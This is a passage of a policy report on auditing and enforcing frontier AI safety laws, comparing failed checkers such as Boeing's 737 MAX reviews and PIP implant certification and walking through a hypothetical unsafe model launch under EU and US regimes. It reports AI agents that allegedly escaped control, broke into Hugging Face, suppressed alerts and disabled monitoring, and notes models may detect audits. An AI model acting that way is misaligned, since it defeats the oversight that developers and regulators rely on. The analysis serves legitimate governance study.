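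During its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated more and more of the work to Boeing, including 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans by November 2016. New software on the plane could push its nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing wrote in its safety assessment that the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials responsible did not find out. The software contributed to both of the MAX's fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

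Boeing's checkers had the access that outside auditors of AI usually lack, but they worked under managers who wanted the plane finished. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congressional investigators later found cases in which checkers knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the checkers individually and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

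The employee-like access that Anthropic has given METR is an attempt to get the knowledge without the boss, because Anthropic cannot dismiss METR's staff.

### Breast implants with a European certificate

Medical device makers in the European Union choose and pay private certifiers, called notified bodies, which compete across the EU. One of these, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP's silicone breast implants. For years, the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that no authority had approved.

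TÜV Rheinland gave notice of its eight visits to PIP's premises between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid evidence of the fraud beforehand. The certifier assessed PIP's quality procedures and design file, but it did not test the implants or examine the purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures.

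Victims then found it hard to hold the certifier responsible. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the discovery. EU law now requires surprise audits at least once every five years.

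An AI auditor that announces which model it will examine, and in which week, gives the developer a similar opportunity. The problem is worse with AI because the model itself may detect that it is being audited.

### Public checkers fail too

Gujarat introduced private audits because public inspections were not working. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports the same four economists' test of adding more public inspections there. They doubled the board's inspection rate at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, partly because the random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. In Gujarat, repairing the private audits seems to have reduced pollution more than adding public inspections did.

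The FAA's own staff did not make up for the failures of Boeing's checkers either. After the first 737 MAX crash, the agency estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

In Germany, the auditor EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. The public financial regulator, BaFin, did no better. In 2019, when the Financial Times reported suspicious accounting, BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the paper's journalists.

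Public enforcement also depends on budgets. In March 2026, the mayor's preliminary plan would have cut funding for the New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 from $81.7 million to $74.7 million, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026). An official told the city council that complaints took six months to become investigations. By November, the mayor had expanded the agency's budget and staff, and its commissioner had made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026).

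A government agency doesn't risk losing a client when it reports a problem, so it has one less motive for leniency. It can still lack money or staff, trust the company too readily, or favor it as a national champion.

### What kept checkers honest

| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who re-checked the work | What the checker risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Hardly anyone | Certification, on paper |
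| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineering colleges | Lower pay from the second year |
| New York hiring software | Employer | Employer | City agency, rarely | No fine under the law |
| US company accounts | Independent directors | Company | PCAOB | Fines, bans and lawsuits |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | FAA, in part | Boeing's displeasure if too strict |
| PIP implants | PIP | PIP | Nobody before the fraud emerged | Damages, after long litigation |

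Re-checking auditors' work has the strongest support. American companies still pay their auditors, yet audits seem to improve where a public body can inspect the work. Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors in Gujarat would have pocketed a higher fee without becoming more accurate if nobody had been measuring their accuracy. The cases of PIP, which hid unapproved silicone before announced inspections, and KPMG, which obtained stolen lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect, suggest that surprise re-checks are better still.

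Taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited probably matters nearly as much, because otherwise auditors with a reputation for leniency win customers. Sarbanes-Oxley partly does this by giving the choice to independent directors. Illinois usefully bans financial ties and fees that depend on the result, but a developer there can still hire whichever auditor it expects to be most lenient.

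A low fee can also be a sign that an audit is unreliable. A regulator could have guessed from prices alone that Gujarat's audits were unreliable, since no auditor can do 40,000 rupees' worth of sampling for 24,000 and stay in business. If a developer bought an AAL-2 audit, which should cost $1 million or more, for a fifth of that, officials would have reason to read the report closely. They would know the fee only if the law made the developer disclose it.

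Liability has a weaker record of keeping checkers honest. TÜV Rheinland was held liable too late to protect PIP's patients, and the risk of lawsuits did not keep Arthur Andersen strict with Enron. Liability may still deter the worst conduct, which is an argument against shielding AI verifiers from it as broadly as the FRONTIER Act's July text does.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In Gujarat, an engineering college could take a second sample from the same chimney and compare the two numbers. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. Two competent auditors could honestly disagree about that, so a government could not base their pay on accuracy the way Gujarat did. Compliance audits are easier to re-check because a second auditor can count the same logs.

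One way to address this is to test auditors on planted faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic's researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. A public body could use such exercises to compare auditors before licensing them, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

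Numbers are another difference. A Gujarat audit team could serve up to 15 plants a year. If a re-checker examined a random fifth of its audits, a team that falsified all 15 would have about a 96 percent chance of having at least one examined:

1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 0.96

An AI auditor with a single client and one audit a year would face only a 20 percent chance of being re-checked. But the country has perhaps five to ten frontier developers, so the government could re-check part of every audit. This would take few people, though they would have to be as skilled as the auditors.

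Assigning auditors at random is also harder for frontier models. The Gujarat researchers could draw from several dozen interchangeable firms, and each visit took about a day. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, and an AAL-2 audit lasts months. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year so it can learn the client's business. An official could still choose from a short list and exclude any auditor that had recently worked for the developer.

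A good reputation may be more valuable when there are fewer clients, because everyone in a small market would hear of a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that, in recent American experience, reputation has not been enough without public oversight.

With so few developers, it would be easier to tell who had skipped a required audit. Hundreds of New York employers could publish no audit without outsiders knowing whether the law required one. If Google published none, people would notice, and it could hardly claim that the law did not apply. Outsiders would be unsure only about developers near a compute threshold, whose training figures they cannot see.

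Brundage and colleagues draw similar lessons for AI. They want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

Donations give METR some independence from the developers whose models it evaluates. A developer that dislikes METR's findings cannot cut its fee, but it can decline to invite METR back. Gujarat's audit reform removed both pressures because plants neither paid nor chose their auditors. An AI law could do the same by requiring developers to pay into a fund in proportion to their spending and having a public body assign the auditors. No frontier AI law in force does this.

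## What can be done when a check is failed

A failed check protects people only if someone can act on it. Suppose a California developer with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to sell it in the EU and throughout the United States. Three weeks before launch, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. The developer's published safety framework promises strong safeguards for any model with that ability. The company's managers decide to launch on time, with a filter that the testers have already bypassed as the only safeguard.

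### Three weeks before the launch

The EU's AI Office would probably know that the model exists, because a developer must notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it might not know about the test, because the Code of Practice does not require the Model Report until launch day.

An insider could warn the office sooner. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where engineers and contractors can report a developer and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. An outside researcher has fewer options because the office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

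The Commission could then demand documents, evaluate the model and request that the developer restrict or withdraw it. It can evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks would be very little time for all this. The office's questions to OpenAI about the July break-in at Hugging Face did not become public until mid-October. If the developer launched the model and the Commission later found a breach, it could impose a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, or $60 million.

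California's SB 53 would not require the developer to tell anyone about the test before launch. The result does not count as a critical safety incident, because the model has not hurt anybody. On launch day the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment. A reader who compared the summary with the framework might notice that the developer had broken its promise, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The act does not let any official stop the launch.

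Until then, the state would depend on an employee willing to talk. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger, and Connecticut has a narrower law that focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. These protections may not be enough. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's suit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, though no court has tested the claim.

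An attorney general who learned of the failed check before the launch could ask a judge to stop it under the general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition that Rob Bonta is using against OpenAI. But the attorney general would have to persuade the judge before anyone had been harmed. Federal officials might also know about the model if the developer had volunteered it for testing. In June they used an export directive to take two Anthropic models off the market, but that power concerns foreigners' access to technology and would be an awkward way to make a company improve a filter.

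New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, would add little. The state would have the developer's registration but not its test results, and would read the same kind of report on launch day. From 2028, Illinois would add an auditor, who would probably record the broken promise as a material deviation at the next annual audit, months after the launch.

Under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the NSA its model and test results before release. The review can take 30 days, so the developer should submit the model at least that long before its planned launch. The NSA could require a better filter, and the developer could not launch without it unless the agency missed its deadline.

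The FRONTIER Act would help less than its emergency powers suggest. If the developer's revenue over the past three years was $3.5 billion, it would fall below the $5 billion threshold for the top tier and would not need a licensed verifier. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend the release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but with no verifier to refer the matter to him, he would have to hear of it from an insider or another agency.

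If the developer had signed the White House Accord, its internal team, external auditor and board committee should all learn of the failed test. The committee could tell the managers to wait. If it did not, nobody outside the company could use the Accord to stop them.

Victims of an attack would learn of the test last, when their lawyers obtained the developer's records.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who learns of the test, and when | Who may stop the launch | Largest penalty |
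|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | AI Office, around launch day; sooner from an insider | Commission | $60 million |
| California SB 53 | In force | Public, on launch day | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| General liability law | In force | Victims, after an attack | A judge, if somebody sues in time | Damages, up to what the company can pay |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal team, auditor and board committee, perhaps before launch | Only the company | None |
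| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Public, on launch day | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Public, on launch day; auditor, at the next audit | Nobody | Same as New York |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA, before launch | NSA, until the developer makes the changes or the deadline passes | No launch during the review |
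| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill | Public, on launch day; auditor, at the next audit | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

### If the developer uses the model only internally

If the managers cancel the launch and use the model on the company's own code instead, most of the table no longer applies, because there is no launch day. Customers and the public would get no report. California and New York would get only their regular confidential summaries of internal risk, and the EU's duties and Gottheimer's bill might not apply.

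The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the Accord's controls cover internal use, but both need somebody to notice the danger, and the developer may not. Hugging Face detected and shut down the July intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. Attorney General Bonta also points to an OpenAI disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports.

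The incident deadlines in the laws are weak because each one runs from the moment the developer learns what happened, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Even a known break-in may not have to be reported. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California judged the Hugging Face attack to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California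 to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would be a real improvement, but monitoring does little for the state unless developers must also report what they find.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In the invented case, such a rule might reveal that the model was writing the company's code, but officials would still need the test result to know why that mattered.

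### If the developer publishes the weights

If the developer instead released the model as open-weight, a better filter would no longer solve the problem, because anyone who downloaded the model could remove the filter. The developer would have to decide whether to publish a model with that ability, and under SB 53 or the Illinois act nobody could review the decision until it was too late.

The Commission could fine the developer $60 million and demand a withdrawal, but that would remove only the official download page. A $10 million daily penalty under the FRONTIER Act would also come too late unless the Secretary's order arrived before publication. Gottheimer's review would come early enough, but the NSA would have to be willing to say that no safeguard was adequate. Under his bill, the review ends in recommended changes, which suits adding a filter better than refusing a release.

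Liability would weaken too, because the developer could blame whoever removed the safeguards. Victims could answer that the developer's own tests had shown what such a person could do with the model. No American court has decided between these arguments for open-weight models.

### If the developer is foreign

The Californian developer is already a foreign company to the Commission. The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, and developers outside the EU have to appoint a representative there. Mätzler lists this appointment among the preparations the AI Office expected companies to finish by August. Officials can therefore send their questions to the representative, and the Commission can threaten the company's European sales.

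If the developer were based in Shenzhen, American state laws would still formally cover it, but an attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no money or staff in the United States. Victims would also struggle to collect damages, because Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. The developer could ignore Gottheimer's review if it was willing to give up American customers.

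The threat of losing the market works against a company that sells subscriptions but does little against one that publishes its weights on a Chinese website, because users in Europe and America do not need to buy anything from it. For such a model, defenders would have to rely on early warning, perhaps from their own government's tests of the published version, and on repairing their software.

### If the developer kept every promise

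If the safety framework in the Californian example required strong safeguards only for models that can shut down a national power grid, the launch with the weak filter would break no promise, and the three state laws would impose no penalty. An Illinois auditor would have to find that the developer had substantially complied, and an auditor under the Accord would probably find the controls operating as intended.

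The EU could still act, because the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies regardless of the developer's framework. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would test the model directly, so it could ignore the framework.

A jury could ignore it as well. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case from 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that had merely followed its own framework would have a weaker excuse than the tug owner, but the jury would hear the case only after an attack.

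### The fines against the companies' revenue

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in about $5.5 million a day. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals less than four and a half hours of that revenue, New York's and Illinois's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about 13 hours, and the EU maximum equals 11 days. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order is the only one in the table that exceeds the company's revenue over the same period.

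State penalties are fixed sums, so they matter even less to the largest companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, or about $1 million every 80 seconds. The EU's 3 percent fine would come to about $12 billion.

The Commission is unlikely to go near that maximum. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google this year under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. The fine was about a quarter of 1 percent of Alphabet's revenue, or a fortieth of the maximum. One competition case is a poor guide to an AI case, but a fortieth of the invented developer's maximum would be $1.5 million.

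California's unfair competition law may lead to larger penalties than SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the total depends mostly on how a judge counts violations. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI admits losing control of its agents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be about $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled, and a million misled users would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant.

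For many companies a delay would cost more than a fine. If the new model would raise the invented developer's revenue by a tenth, a 60-day review would cost it about $33 million in sales. In Help Net Security, Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-backup company Veeam, expects corrective orders in Europe to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

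### A 30-day review and an annual audit at the pace of releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. To meet the December date under Gottheimer's bill, it would have had to submit GPT-5.2 by 11 November, the day before it released GPT-5.1. If the NSA had extended the review to 60 days, the deadline would have been 12 October. Developers often keep training and testing a model until shortly before launch, so OpenAI would have had to finish GPT-5.2 earlier or launch it later.

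That is a drawback, but the NSA could probably keep up with flagship models. OpenAI released four between August 2025 and early February 2026, counting GPT-5.3-Codex, a rate of eight a year. If five developers each released models at that rate, the agency would receive 40 a year. At 30 days each, it would have three or four under review at any time, or six or seven if it extended every review. Small updates would add to those numbers if officials counted them as substantial modifications.

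An annual audit would cover about eight of those models. If the first had violated the company's framework, the public might not learn of it for more than a year, including the time the auditor needs to write the report and the 30 days Illinois allows for publishing it. By then, customers would have moved to a newer model, so the finding could still support a penalty but would come too late to protect users of the old one.

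### The enforcement record to December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California had announced a fine or an order to restrict or withdraw a model under its frontier AI law. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January, sets duties for models above 10^26 FLOP, but the government promised at the outset not to fine anyone for at least a year.

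Authorities have acted mostly under older and more general laws:

| Action | Date (2026) | Legal basis | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to users | June | General state law | No ruling reported |
| US directive against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | June | Export controls | Lifted on 30 June |
| EU information requests to model developers | August | AI Act | No sanction announced |
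| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins | By mid-October | AI Act | Both replied; formal proceedings reportedly planned |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI over harm to users | October | General state law | No ruling reported |
| California's suit against OpenAI over break-ins | November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No ruling |

The EU's requests are therefore the only formal steps in the table under a frontier AI law. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information" and asked developers whose models carry systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq notes that a request under the Act must set a deadline and warn the company of possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The legal threat is real, but so far it applies only to companies that give such answers.

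California's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 punishes, but the complaint's title page does not cite that law. Reuters reports that the suit is the first by a state over the break-ins and that several other attorneys general are investigating.

The suits over harm to users concern a different danger. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk, and the eight states allege that ChatGPT coached people to harm themselves or others. People who say the chatbot harmed them have also sued, including more than 30 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These cases could influence how judges treat AI companies' promises, but none is about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

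The EU has been enforcing its rules for only four months. The Commission told Soares in July that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while researchers and campaign groups urged it to use its new powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By early November, three months in, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against anyone.
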